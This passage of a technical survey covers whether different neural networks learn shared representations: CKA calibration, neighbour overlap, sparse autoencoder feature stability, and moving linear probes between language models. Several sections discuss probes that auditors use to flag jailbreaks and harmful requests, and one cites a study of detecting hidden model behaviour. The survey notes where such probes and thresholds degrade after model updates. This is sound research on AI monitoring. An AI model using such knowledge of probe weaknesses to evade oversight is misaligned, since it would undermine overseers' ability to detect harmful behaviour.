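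Gröger and colleagues also report that models agree on which inputs are neighbours but not on how far apart they are. They tested this with a version of CKA that counts only very close inputs, where two inputs at distance d have similarity exp(−d²/2σ²), with σ = 0.1. At a distance of 0.5, this similarity is about 0.000004, so unless inputs are extremely close, each one is similar only to itself. Two models would then score close to 1 however the experimenter paired their inputs. The raw scores were near 1, so finding no alignment after calibration is weak evidence that the models disagree about distances.

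### Shared relations and shared distances

In September 2026, You and colleagues objected that the two measures Gröger and colleagues had compared differ in two ways at once. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on them. To separate these differences, You and colleagues added a global score that ignores exact distances. They built a minimum spanning tree for each model, which is the set of links that connects all inputs with the smallest total length, and counted the links that the two models' trees share.

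After calibration, this overlap rose with model size, much as neighbour overlap did. Across the same 204 pairs, the two scores had a rank correlation of 0.968. You and colleagues conclude that models also converge on global relations but much less on distances.

The distance test used the weights described earlier, which shrink as the two models' distances for a shared neighbour diverge. Neighbour overlap kept 85.6% of its value at τ = 1, 39.2% at τ = 0.1 and 5.8% at τ = 0.01. A smaller τ makes the comparison stricter, and this τ is separate from the calibration threshold. The large drop partly reflects how strict the last setting is, since a mismatch of only 1% already cuts a neighbour's weight to 0.37. Mismatches that followed an exponential distribution with an average of 16% would give 86%, 38% and 6%, though this estimate is rough because calibration and the choice of layers also affect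 the scores. The growth in overlap with model size also flattened as the comparison became stricter, which is better evidence that distances don't converge in the same way.

However, the spanning tree adds less than it seems to. Shi and colleagues note that it always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. If that link were missing, adding it and removing a longer one would make the tree shorter. In their tests on vision and language models, these links made up about 88% of the links that two trees shared. The remaining links matched more often than chance in most pairs, but they showed no established trend with model size, so the evidence for growing global agreement is thin.

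### A lattice of criteria

In October 2026, Shi and colleagues argued that these studies disagree partly because they apply different tests. They define an alignment criterion by which relation it compares, how much error it allows, how many inputs and neighbours it uses, and how it prepares and calibrates the scores. One criterion is stronger than another if every pair of models that passes the first also passes the second.

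Suppose the distances between three states are 2, 3 and 4 in run A. If they are 4, 6 and 8 in run B, the runs agree up to a common scale, and CKA is 1. If they are 3, 3.5 and 4.5 in run C, runs A and C agree only on the order of the distances, which is enough to give them the same nearest neighbours and the same spanning tree. Agreement on neighbours doesn't imply agreement on the tree, or vice versa. The criteria form a lattice, in which any two have a weakest criterion that implies both and a strongest one that both imply.

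In its ideal form, the Platonic hypothesis is that representations agree on all distances, which is the top of the lattice, but the evidence for it comes from shared neighbours, near the bottom. Every relation in the lattice is based on distances, so two runs can fail even the neighbour test when an exact linear map connects their representations.

### Calibrating the best layer

Shi and colleagues also argue that Gröger and colleagues' calibration can remove a trend in CKA. Suppose one pair of layers scores 0.50 with a chance level of 0.10, and another scores 0.45 with a chance level of 0.40. The calibration combines the highest score, 0.50, with the highest chance level, 0.40, even though they come from different pairs. The calibrated maximum is therefore (0.50 − 0.40)/(1 − 0.40) = 0.17, whereas the first pair alone would get 0.44. If the highest chance level grows faster with model size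 than the highest score, the trend can disappear or reverse.

The test covered four families of language models. The table shows the average rank correlation between model size and the highest CKA score across all layer pairs.

| Family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

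When the researchers fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of each model, the calibrated trend kept its sign in all four families. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question. The evidence is limited because LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA each had only three model sizes, too few for a significant trend. Calibrating each layer pair before taking the maximum also reversed the LLaMA-1 trend, which they had not expected.

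The two studies also disagree about CKA with the small-sample correction. In Gröger and colleagues' table, calibration removed its trend, but Shi and colleagues found that calibration changed it by at most 0.06 in any family. The difference might arise because Gröger and colleagues ranked all the language models together, while Shi and colleagues compared sizes within each family.

Even the trend in shared neighbours depends on the preprocessing. Huh and colleagues clip extreme values before scaling each latent to length 1. With clipping, neighbour overlap in the middle layers had a correlation of 0.84 with model size in the BLOOMZ family. Without it, the correlation was −0.92, and the trend in CKA also reversed.

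Neighbour overlap also depends on the number of inputs. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026), by Koepke and colleagues, reports that it collapses on larger datasets. When Shi and colleagues increased the number of images from 256 to 16,384, the median overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. With more images, the ten nearest neighbours are closer, so the test is finer. Chance overlap fell even faster, so the measured overlap rose from about 2 times chance to 14 times. A verifier who wanted to borrow labels from the ten nearest neighbours would still find almost none in common. Pairs of Pythia-410M models that differed only in their seed had higher overlap, which hardly changed with the number of images.

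### What makes independent runs agree

Shi and colleagues also studied which criteria independent runs meet reliably. They started with a linear autoencoder, which multiplies its input by one matrix to get a latent, then multiplies the latent by another to reconstruct the input. As with a JEPA, any invertible change to the latents leaves the output the same if the second matrix reverses it. Under idealised gradient descent, the initial weights determine how much the latents are stretched, however much data the model is trained on.

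Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, removes the freedom to stretch coordinates but still allows rotation. Suppose one matrix multiplies a coordinate by v and the other divides it by v. The penalty is then proportional to v² + 1/v², which is 4.25 at v = 2 and reaches its minimum of 2 at v = 1.

In the experiment, none of the 48 pairs of runs without weight decay met the criteria for neighbours, distances or CKA at any finite sample size. With weight decay, pairs reliably met all three with at least 4,096 training examples. At those sizes, runs without weight decay still learned the same subspace, so a linear map could translate between them. Small neural networks only partly followed the theory. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, all 96 pairs trained on 250,000 images agreed on neighbours even without weight decay.

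A second model tests whether different training objectives can produce the pattern that Gröger and colleagues describe. One learner recovers the similarities in Huh and colleagues' formula, and the other recovers an exponential function of them. The second learner's squared distances are

2(1 − e^(−D/2t)),

where D is the first learner's squared distance and t is a constant. With t = 0.5, squared distances of 0.5, 1 and 2 become 0.79, 1.26 and 1.73. Their order stays the same, but their proportions change.

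The researchers trained each learner 192 times at each of eight sample sizes, 3,072 runs in total. None of 96 pairs agreed on the complete order of distances among eight inputs with up to about 270 million examples, but 94 did with about 17 billion. At the largest sample size, all 96 pairs still disagreed on the distances themselves until the researchers undid the curve.

This possible explanation doesn't fit the trained networks. When the researchers used the two objectives on image networks, even the neighbours differed in all 64 pairs. In the pretrained vision and language models, allowing a curve explained almost no more of the difference in distances than a change of scale and a shift did.

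### Shared attributes with different directions

Bangachev and colleagues offer another explanation for the shared neighbours. They suggest that different models encode the same attributes for a given object, and that each model represents the object as a weighted sum of its attributes' directions. The directions and weights can differ between models.

Suppose every object has four attributes with equal weights, and a model represents the attributes as directions at right angles to each other. Two objects that share three attributes then have a cosine similarity of 0.75, and two that share one have a similarity of 0.25. These values are the same in every such model, whichever directions it uses. If the weights vary or the directions overlap, the exact similarities change, but objects with many attributes in common tend to remain neighbours.

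To test this, they used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a latent as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. These features often matched better between vision and language models than the original latents did. Subtracting each model's average latent and rescaling the result to length 1 also improved agreement. Language models and text-embedding models agreed more on common words than on rare ones, which suggests some of the disagreement is noise from too little training data.

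Shared attributes do not guarantee a linear map between two models. As an exaggerated example, suppose three attributes have directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees in run A, and at 0, 60 and 120 degrees in run B. The run A directions add up to zero, so any linear map would send them to three vectors that also add up to zero. The run B directions don't add up to zero, so no linear map can match all three. This mismatch can occur whenever a model has more attributes than coordinates.

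### What agreement leaves open

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) adds a philosophical objection, that similar latents don't show what the latents represent. It cites Jerry Fodor's disjunction problem. If a brain state occurs when someone sees a dog, but also when they see a horse in poor light, correlation alone can't establish whether the state represents "dog" or "dog or badly lit horse".

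The ball on the table raises the same problem. If its shadow always moves with it, two runs could have identical latents, and a verifier still wouldn't know whether they track the ball or the shadow. The verifier would need states that break the usual link between ball and shadow, such as a frame with a second lamp, rather than more paired states of the same kind. Landau and Keren also recommend examining how the rest of the system uses a latent, because on functional theories of representation, a latent's use helps determine its content.

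They distinguish the claim that models learn a shared statistical structure from the stronger claim that models approach the structure of reality, and they object mainly to the second. They also treat the recalibration as a practical example of Fodor's problem. This goes beyond the result, because Gröger and colleagues measured chance similarity between models, not whether a latent represents one thing or another.

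### Translating text embeddings without pairs

Similarity scores compare models on inputs that the experimenter has already paired. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha et al., 2025) introduced vec2vec, which learns without any pairs to translate between the embeddings of different text models, meaning the vectors they assign to whole texts.

vec2vec uses a small network to map each model's embeddings into a common space and another to map them back out. As in Yuan and Søgaard's unpaired method for Othello models, training makes the translations hard to distinguish from real embeddings. Many wrong translations could pass that test, so vec2vec adds two requirements. Translating an embedding to the other model and back should return the original, and texts that were similar before translation should stay similar.

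For the best pairs of models, the translated embeddings had a cosine similarity of up to 0.92 with the correct ones, which leaves an error of about 39% of the embedding's length. Cosine similarity can also be high because all embeddings share a fixed component, as with the Othello scores. But in the best cases, vec2vec matched more than 8,000 shuffled embeddings to their correct counterparts without an error, which a fixed component could not explain. Jha and colleagues could also infer topics and other attributes of texts from the translations, and for some pairs of models they recovered some information from as many as 80% of a set of emails.

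This goes beyond a similarity score in two ways. The geometry of the embeddings was distinctive enough to show which ones belonged together, and the researchers built a working translator they could test on specific content. The translator is nonlinear, however, so a verifier would have to translate each latent before applying the original probe. The results were also weaker for CLIP, which learns from images as well as text.

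The method could be harder to apply to world models because it depends on the cloud of latents having a recognisable shape. LeJEPA's ideal cloud looks the same under any rotation, so a verifier could not identify the rotation that connects two runs from unpaired latents and would still need paired states.

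## Sparse autoencoder features: whether a list of concepts survives a second run

A linear probe can find only a concept that the experimenter chose in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) produces a list of candidate concepts from the latents, and researchers name the concepts afterwards. If a second training run produced the same list, a verifier could keep using the names. Most tests of whether the list recurs have used language models and image encoders, but one study covers robot policies that predict future states.

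### From latents to named features

An SAE is a small network that researchers train on the latents of a finished model. It turns a latent h into a long list of coefficients z, most of them zero, and rebuilds the latent from them:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc), ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec.

Each column of W_dec is a direction in latent space. A feature is one of these directions together with its coefficient on each input. Training minimises

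‖h − ĥ‖² + αL(z),

where L(z) is a penalty that keeps most coefficients at zero. In the older design, σ replaces negative values with zero and L(z) is the sum of the coefficients, known as an L1 penalty. A TopK SAE needs no such penalty because it keeps only the k largest coefficients.

In a model of the ball and table, one feature might be active whenever the ball is near the left edge. To name a feature, researchers usually show a language model the inputs on which the feature is most active and ask for a description. They score the description by how well a language model can use it to predict where else the feature is active.

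### Matching two lists

The order of the features is arbitrary, so researchers match them by the cosine similarity of their directions. They often count two features as the same if the cosine is at least 0.7, which allows angles of up to about 46 degrees. They can pair each feature with the most similar one in the other SAE, or use the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity.

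Suppose part of a model's latent lies in a plane. SAE A describes the plane with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and SAE B with (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). In the best one-to-one pairing, both pairs have a cosine of 0.6, so by this rule the two SAEs share no features. Without the one-to-one rule, A's second feature would match B's first at 0.8. In practice, the two rules rarely disagree this much. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found that both rules gave almost the same set of matched features.

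Both SAEs nevertheless reconstruct the plane without error. The latent (3, 4) has coefficients 3 and 4 in A, and 5 and 0 in B. The latent (0, 5) has coefficients 0 and 5 in A, and 4 and 3 in B. The coefficients add up to 12 in both SAEs, so the L1 loss on these two latents doesn't favor either one.

Comparing feature directions only makes sense if both SAEs were trained on the same model, because two models' latents may differ by a rotation. After a random rotation in 384 dimensions, the typical cosine between two directions for the same concept would be about 0.05. To compare two models, researchers have to map one model's latents into the other's coordinates first, or compare when the features are active. They also need to know how well two SAEs trained on the same model agree, since a poor match between models could be due to the SAEs alone.

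### How many features reappear

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 features each on one layer of the language model Pythia 160M, using the same data in the same order. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder weights and its decoder weights both matched it to the same feature in the other SAE, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for each. Only 42% of features were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 features on one layer of the larger Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

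Comparing SAEs from more seeds matched more features, but only slowly. Across nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of an average SAE's features still had no match in any of the other eight. Overlap fell when Paulo and Belrose enlarged the dictionary or allowed more active features per input, and rose when they trained the SAEs for longer. SAEs with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs, even with a similar number of active features.

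Some unmatched features had clear meanings. One activated on abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1. Its assigned partner in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with it and seemed to respond to characters inside longer words. A verifier who had only the second SAE might wrongly conclude that the model does not represent these citations.

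Gerasimov and colleagues measured stability for each feature separately. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. For every feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a direction with a cosine of at least 0.7:

p̂ = (number of SAEs with a match) / 95.

The average was about 0.75, so a second SAE would be expected to match about three quarters of the features. This is much higher than 42%, but the model was different and the encoder weights did not have to match. Features counted as stable if p̂ was at least 0.95 and unstable if it was at most 0.05. About 52% were stable and 10% unstable, although another table in the paper gives 45% and 8% for what appears to be the same setup.

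Unstable features were active less often and usually responded to spelling, such as "Tor" at the start of a word. Stable ones more often responded to phrases and their function, such as "so as to" and other expressions of purpose. Removing unstable features damaged GPT-2's predictions less than removing a quarter as many stable ones.

A feature with a convincing description is not necessarily stable. SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights learned few stable features, but many of the feature descriptions still scored highly.

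### Different axes in the same subspace

Gerasimov and colleagues found that the main directions of one SAE's unstable features also accounted for much of the variation among another's, which would not be expected if these features were pure noise. They suggest that the SAEs find the same subspace but divide it up differently, as in the plane example.

This subspace had an effective rank, roughly the number of dimensions over which the features spread, of 59% to 65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, compared with about 80% for stable features. A verifier who knew the subspace would still have to search at least 450 dimensions.

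To test whether a shared subspace can cause instability, the researchers built artificial latents of 32 numbers, each the sum of eight features from a known set of 100. Eighty features pointed in general directions, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. SAEs trained with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but the features they learned for the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time. Confining features to a plane is therefore enough to make them unstable. The researchers acknowledge that some unstable features in real models may have other causes.

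Different axes cannot fully explain the unmatched features, even in the artificial case. At a threshold of 0.7, any direction in a plane matches a quarter of the other directions in that plane. If each SAE had placed 20 features in the plane at random angles, almost all of them would have had a match, so the learned features must have bunched together or pointed partly out of the plane.

In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) found that features with many close neighbours in their own SAE were more stable. They had expected these features to be less stable, because a crowded region leaves more freedom to choose axes. Crowding might also make accidental matches more likely, so they compared when matched features were active. The median correlation was 0.90 for the best matches and at most 0.03 for the second-best, which suggests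 that stable features are the same from run to run. This check covered only stable features, so it doesn't contradict the subspace explanation for unstable ones.

They also report that a classifier using six statistics from a single SAE ranked a stable feature above an unstable one about 87% of the time. A verifier could use the classifier to judge, without training more SAEs, which features are likely to reappear.

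### Removing a feature and its match

Two features with similar directions can still be active on different inputs. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) tested whether matched features have the same effect in the image encoders DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li removed one SAE's feature from a layer, separately removed the matching feature found by another SAE, and compared the changes in the encoder's output. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most 25% of the first change's squared size. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the encoder, layer and dictionary size. None passed when Li shuffled the matches or used an SAE with random directions.

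The same error, measured at the layer where the features are removed, is

1 + r² − 2rcρ,

where c is the cosine between the two directions, ρ is the cosine between the features' activations across image patches, and r is the ratio of their strengths. If r = 1 and both cosines are 0.9, the error is 0.38, which is too high to pass. Even with the best possible r, it can only reach 0.25 if cρ is at least 0.87. A direction cosine of 0.7 is therefore not enough for a verifier who wants to replace one feature with its match. This formula wrongly predicted the output test for at most 1.3% of pairs in any setting on the first test images, although Li added it after seeing the main results.

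### Ways to make the list more stable, and their costs

The choice of SAE strongly affects stability. The table shows results from Gerasimov and colleagues for SAEs with the same dictionary size on the same layer of GPT-2. JumpReLU learns an activation threshold for each feature, and HierarchicalTopK is trained to reconstruct latents well with several numbers of active features.

| SAE type | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
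|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The more stable types of autoencoder leave out more of the latent, and a concept in the missing part would not appear on the list. Longer training made TopK features more stable, but about 8% were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

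Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added a penalty on large weights to TopK SAEs trained on Pythia-70M. Among features still in use, the share that met Paulo and Belrose's criterion across seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%. However, the penalty left about 90% of the dictionary unused, with 1,699 of 16,384 features remaining in one setting, so the number of shared features rose much less than the percentage, from at most about 330 to about 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that most of the benefit comes from the smaller dictionary, but they did not test this by training a small SAE without the penalty.

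Their starting point was also unusually low, since without the penalty fewer than 10% of features had a match by decoder direction alone. On the same model at a similar depth, Lim and colleagues found that 64% of features matched in both of two other SAEs after a billion training tokens. Training length might explain the gap, because after 50 million tokens only 15% of the features Lim and colleagues could label were stable. The penalty might therefore help less in SAEs trained for longer.

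Pooling features from several SAEs avoids most of the loss in reconstruction. Gerasimov and colleagues removed near-duplicates from such a pool, kept the 16,384 most reproducible features and briefly trained the resulting SAE, which explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one. However, this method requires training several SAEs first, and the final training made some features less reproducible again. Pooling can also discard a meaningful feature that only one SAE found, such as the one for court citations.

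### Robot policies and Cosmos

In *Beyond Task Success*, Mai, Zhu and Do (2026) trained SAEs on seven robot policies. Three choose actions directly from images and instructions. The other four, called world-action models, also learn to predict future states. Mai and colleagues used a classifier trained on hand-labelled examples to sort features into memorised, reactive and predictive. On one benchmark, 53% of the features for imagined futures in the world-action model LingBot-VA were predictive, compared with 6% in Cosmos Policy. In the direct policies, the share was never above 1.2%.

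Mai and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders with five seeds on Cosmos Policy and on X-VLA, a direct policy, to check that the features did not depend on the seed. They plotted the five most stable features during one robot episode. In X-VLA, these features were mostly inactive at first and stayed active once the robot began to handle an object. The features in Cosmos Policy varied more, but their timing also recurred across seeds. Mai and colleagues conclude that the features reflect structure in the policies.

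Similar timing is weak evidence that features are the same. One SAE might have a feature for "gripper closed" and another a feature for "cup off the table". If a robot lifts a cup almost as soon as it grips it, the two features' activations over time would look nearly identical, even if their directions were at right angles. In Li's formula, with ρ = 1, r = 1 and c = 0, the error would be 2, twice as large as if the second feature were not removed.

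Mai and colleagues report no comparison of the features' directions. They rescaled the activations for the plot, which hides differences in strength. They also selected the features for their consistency. A better test would match features by direction and compare their activations over many episodes, including some in which the gripper closes without lifting anything. The researchers describe their SAE evidence as associative rather than causal.

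Overall statistics may be more reproducible than individual features. *PhysSAE* (2026), which studies neural networks that solve physics equations, reports an average cosine of only about 0.35 between matched features from different SAE seeds. But its measure of how causal effects are localised was stable across separately trained networks. The share of predictive features in a robot policy might be similarly stable. Mai and colleagues could check this by reporting the share for all five seeds.

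### Features shared between different models

One way to compare different models is to give them a single SAE. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) uses adapters to convert the latents of four language models into a common space and trains one TopK SAE there, with 32 active features at a time. For the same text, any two models shared about 24 of their 32 active features. The overlap was similar for pairs that included OLMo, a language model the SAE was not trained on. One feature responded to cardinal numbers in several models, including OLMo.

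However, the adapters had already aligned the latents, and every model used the same SAE dictionary. The result shows that models can share a list of features, but it doesn't show that separate SAEs would discover the same list. Li makes a similar point about a method by Thasarathan and colleagues, which aligns concepts across several vision models by construction because it trains one SAE on all of them. Some evidence also comes from separate SAEs. Lim and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Lan and colleagues, which found that feature spaces recur across language models, especially in the middle layers.

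A verifier could try a shared SAE on two world models if it had adapters to align their latents. But retraining the SAE with another seed could produce a different list of concepts, so the verifier and both developers would need to use the same trained copy.

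## Reusing a probe on another model or a later version

Suppose an auditor has a probe that reads a concept from a model's latents, and the developer replaces the model. Training a new probe means labelling examples again and running them through the new model. The auditor could avoid this by using the old probe unchanged or converting it with a map between the two models. Researchers have tested both options mainly on language models, whose latents are the vectors that pass from layer to layer as the model processes text.

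### Two rules for moving a vector

Suppose an invertible matrix W turns the old model's latents into the new model's, so that z₂ = Wz₁. If we add a displacement δ to a state in the old model, the new latent becomes Wz₁ + Wδ, so displacements move by W. A probe follows a different rule because it has to give the same reading in both models. Since z₁ = W⁻¹z₂,

aᵀz₁ = aᵀW⁻¹z₂ = (W⁻ᵀa)ᵀz₂,

where W⁻ᵀ is the transpose of W's inverse. The new probe is therefore W⁻ᵀa.

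Suppose W = diag(2, 1), which doubles the first coordinate. The old model represents a ball's position on a table as (x, y), and the auditor's probe, (1, 1), computes x + y. For a ball at (3, 4), the probe gives 7. The new model represents this state as (6, 4). The probe rule converts the probe to (0.5, 1), which still gives 3 + 4 = 7, but the displacement rule converts it to (2, 1), which gives 12 + 4 = 16. Using the displacement rule can also reverse the order of two states. A ball at (5, 1) has a lower sum, 6, but the new model represents it as (10, 1), so the vector (2, 1) gives it a higher reading, 21.

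The opposite mistake produces the wrong edit. The displacement (1, 1) should become (2, 1). If we add (0.5, 1) instead, the ball moves by only 0.25 in the first direction.

The two rules agree for every vector only if W is a rotation or reflection. If W also changes the scale uniformly, they give vectors with the same direction but different lengths.

If the two models' latents have different numbers of dimensions, W has no inverse, so researchers fit a separate map in the other direction, z₁ ≈ Vz₂ + c, and use Vᵀa as the new probe. The full reading is (Vᵀa)ᵀz₂ + aᵀc. Leaving out the constant aᵀc doesn't change which states score higher, but it matters if the auditor uses a fixed threshold. Inverting a regression map can also magnify noise, as may have happened with the two JEPAs, and fitting V directly avoids this.

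### Moving eleven probes from Qwen to Mistral

*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) gives a reason to expect such a map between language models. Suppose two models give every next word the same score on every text. Each model computes its scores by multiplying its last latent z by a matrix Λ, so Λ₁z₁ = Λ₂z₂. If the latents have the same size and span their space, and neither matrix discards any direction, an invertible linear map turns z₁ into z₂.

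The proof covers only the last layer, and a later version designed to behave differently meets the proof's condition only approximately. Lee and Kondor also prove an approximate version of the result. The argument does not carry over to JEPAs in general, because each JEPA predicts its own latents, so two perfect models need not have any outputs in common.

A linear probe stays linear when we convert it with such a map, and a quadratic probe stays quadratic. This matters for concepts like disc colour in Othello, which is the product of "mine or yours" and whose turn it is. In an artificial test with the same structure, a linear probe was 50% accurate and a quadratic probe was 100% accurate.

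For the main experiment, Lee and Kondor trained 11 probes on the language model Qwen2.5-7B, five for the concepts in the table below and six for specific kinds of harmful content. They kept only the directions these probes use, then mapped another model's latents onto those directions using unlabelled texts that both models had processed. The scores are AUROC, the probability that a random example with the concept scores higher than a random example without it, so chance is 0.5. The last column shows the scores of a classifier that used labelled texts and word counts but no latents.

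| Concept | Qwen-7B, original probe | Qwen-3B | Mistral-7B | Untrained network | Word counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.976 | 0.952 | 0.926 | 0.580 | 0.903 |
| Jailbreaking | 0.974 | 0.932 | 0.669 | 0.522 | 0.981 |
| Harmful content | 0.791 | 0.772 | 0.773 | 0.632 | Not tested |
| Sentiment | 0.975 | 0.966 | 0.972 | 0.511 | 0.834 |
| Moderation | 0.890 | 0.836 | 0.820 | 0.512 | 0.874 |

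The untrained network shows that the method doesn't produce good scores from arbitrary latents, although that network still reached 0.63 on harmful content. Word counts are a stronger baseline. They beat the converted probes on jailbreaking and roughly matched them on moderation, so the latents gave a large benefit only on sentiment. On toxicity texts chosen so that both classes used similar words, word counts fell to 0.71 and the probe on Qwen-3B to 0.85.

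The jailbreaking score of 0.669 on Mistral is doubtful. In another test, Lee and Kondor report an average of 0.883 on Mistral for the same five concepts with the same kind of probe set. If jailbreaking scored 0.669 there too, the other four would have to average 0.94, but in the table they average 0.87. In a third test, with a slightly larger set of probes, jailbreaking scored 0.927 on Mistral after its own probe was removed. The low score may therefore depend on details of the set-up or be an error.

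Transfer improved as the number of paired texts grew from 100 to 76,000, but the choice of texts could matter more. With 5,000 film reviews as the paired texts, the sentiment probe scored 0.966 on Qwen-3B, while the toxicity probe scored 0.596 and the jailbreaking probe 0.523. With conversations from a toxicity dataset, those last two scores rose to 0.902 and 0.941. Film reviews rarely activate the directions that the toxicity probe reads, so the map can't learn which directions match them in the other model. For the same reason, a map fitted to frames in which the ball never moves could not convert a probe for the ball's position.

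Mapping the full latents instead of the 11 directions let other probes transfer too. A probe for privacy violations scored 0.93 on Mistral with a full map, compared with 0.68 through a set of eight other probes. Lee and Kondor still prefer the restricted map, because an auditor without labels can get some indication of which concepts it covers by checking what share of a new probe's weights lies in the directions already covered. Across 18 concepts, this share correlated with the transferred score at 0.74 to 0.80, but it was unreliable for single concepts. The privacy probe, with about a fifth of its weights covered, scored below chance in one test.

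### Why a fixed probe can survive a rotated direction

A later version of a model often starts from the earlier version's weights, so it may inherit the earlier version's coordinates. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) tested whether an auditor can reuse a probe on such a successor without any map. He trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each. One successor had been distilled, meaning trained further on texts written by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and the other had been trained further to follow instructions.

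The training prompts came from XSTest, in which safe and unsafe requests share alarming words, such as "kill", which can also mean stopping a computer program. The original probes had AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.93, compared with 0.73 for the best classifier that used only the text. Tsatsos also measured how far the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had turned.

| Base model | Distilled: angle | Distilled: change in AUROC | Instruction-tuned: angle | Instruction-tuned: change in AUROC |
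|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 34.9° | −0.003 | 33.6° | −0.006 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.1° | −0.011 | 24.2° | +0.017 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 31.2° | +0.003 | 17.4° | +0.027 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 30.5° | +0.010 | 17.1° | +0.006 |

Part of the explanation is that AUROC falls slowly as a probe becomes misaligned. Suppose the two classes' average latents are 2 standard deviations apart along the probe's direction, which gives an AUROC of 0.92. If the difference between them turns 30 degrees away from that direction without changing length, the distance along the probe's direction shrinks to 1.73 standard deviations, and the AUROC is still 0.89.

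The angle can also grow without reducing the separation the probe measures. If the difference changes from (2, 0) to (2, 1.15), it has turned by 30 degrees, but the probe (1, 0) still gives 2, because changes at right angles to the probe's weights don't affect its output. Tsatsos found signs of this in the distilled models, where the probes kept 88% to 98% of the available separation between classes, compared with the 82% to 86% expected from the angles alone. He treats the finding as exploratory because it rests on four models.

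Across the eight pairs in the table, the angle and the change in AUROC have a correlation of −0.78, so larger rotations tended to go with worse results, although Tsatsos sees no clear relation. On a second set of prompts the correlation was only −0.37, and the intervals around most of the changes include zero. The angle is a poor guide mainly because even a rotation of 35 degrees barely lowered the AUROC. Directions for unrelated properties, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", rotated by similar amounts under distillation.

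A stable AUROC doesn't guarantee a stable threshold. If an update adds the same vector to every latent, the probe's readings all shift by the same amount, so their order is unchanged but many could cross the threshold. On the second prompt set, the default threshold flagged 29% to 42% of harmless but alarming requests on the base models and 38% to 68% on the distilled ones. Even on the same model, a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe XSTest prompts caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in the second set.

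These results depend on the models sharing an ancestor. Tsatsos cites a 2024 study by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, in which a direction for detecting hidden behaviour worked across models only when they had the same base. Even with a shared ancestor, a probe may fail on anything the update adds. For example, probes fitted on the old cities could misplace the Atlantis cities.

### Reading a concept and changing it

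Steering means adding a vector to a model's latents to change what the model does. Researchers often reuse a probe's weights as this vector, but the best probe and the best steering vector can differ even within one model. Suppose two classes have averages that differ by (1, 1), and examples within each class have a standard deviation of 1 along the first coordinate and 3 along the second. The best linear probe is proportional to (1, 1/9) because the second coordinate is noisier, but moving one class's average to the other's requires adding (1, 1).

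Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared directions between these two extremes in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. They scaled the vectors so that each changed the model's predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount. The best probes for truthfulness and sentiment had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference between class averages. For truthfulness, though, the difference between averages steered better, and the best probe had only 21% to 64% of its effect. For sentiment, the two steered about equally well.

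They then moved both kinds of vector between models, using maps fitted on sentences from Wikipedia. Converted probes kept 81% to 91% of the target model's above-chance AUROC. Converted steering vectors had 44% to 93% of the effect of the target's own vectors, and did worse than the probes in 11 of 12 comparisons. Part of the probes' advantage comes from using AUROC, which can't exceed 1, so a probe can lose much of its separation while losing little AUROC. When Sadeghi and Becker compared separation instead, probes kept 65% to 79% of it and did better than the steering vectors in only nine comparisons. The 12 comparisons are not independent, because they all come from the same three models.

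The experiment confirms that the choice between the two rules matters in practice. Probes moved into Gemma kept 86% to 91% of the above-chance AUROC under the probe rule, but at most 17% under the displacement rule. Steering vectors moved out of Gemma had 62% to 81% of the expected effect under the displacement rule, but at most 7% under the probe rule. A Procrustes map gives the same vector under both rules. Probes moved with it did about as well as those moved with the probe rule in ten comparisons and worse in two.

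The maps explained only 13% to 47% of the variance in the latents for the truthfulness and sentiment texts, yet the probes still worked. A map can therefore preserve a particular concept despite a low R² for the whole latent, and a high R² doesn't guarantee that the concept carried over.

*Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) applied the same two rules to sparse autoencoders. Encoder weights detect a feature, so they are transferred like probes, and decoder weights write the feature back into the latent, so they are transferred like displacements. The transferred dictionary keeps its feature names in the new model. It reconstructed latents less well than a newly trained dictionary, but starting further training from it saved 30% to 50% of the computation at high accuracy.

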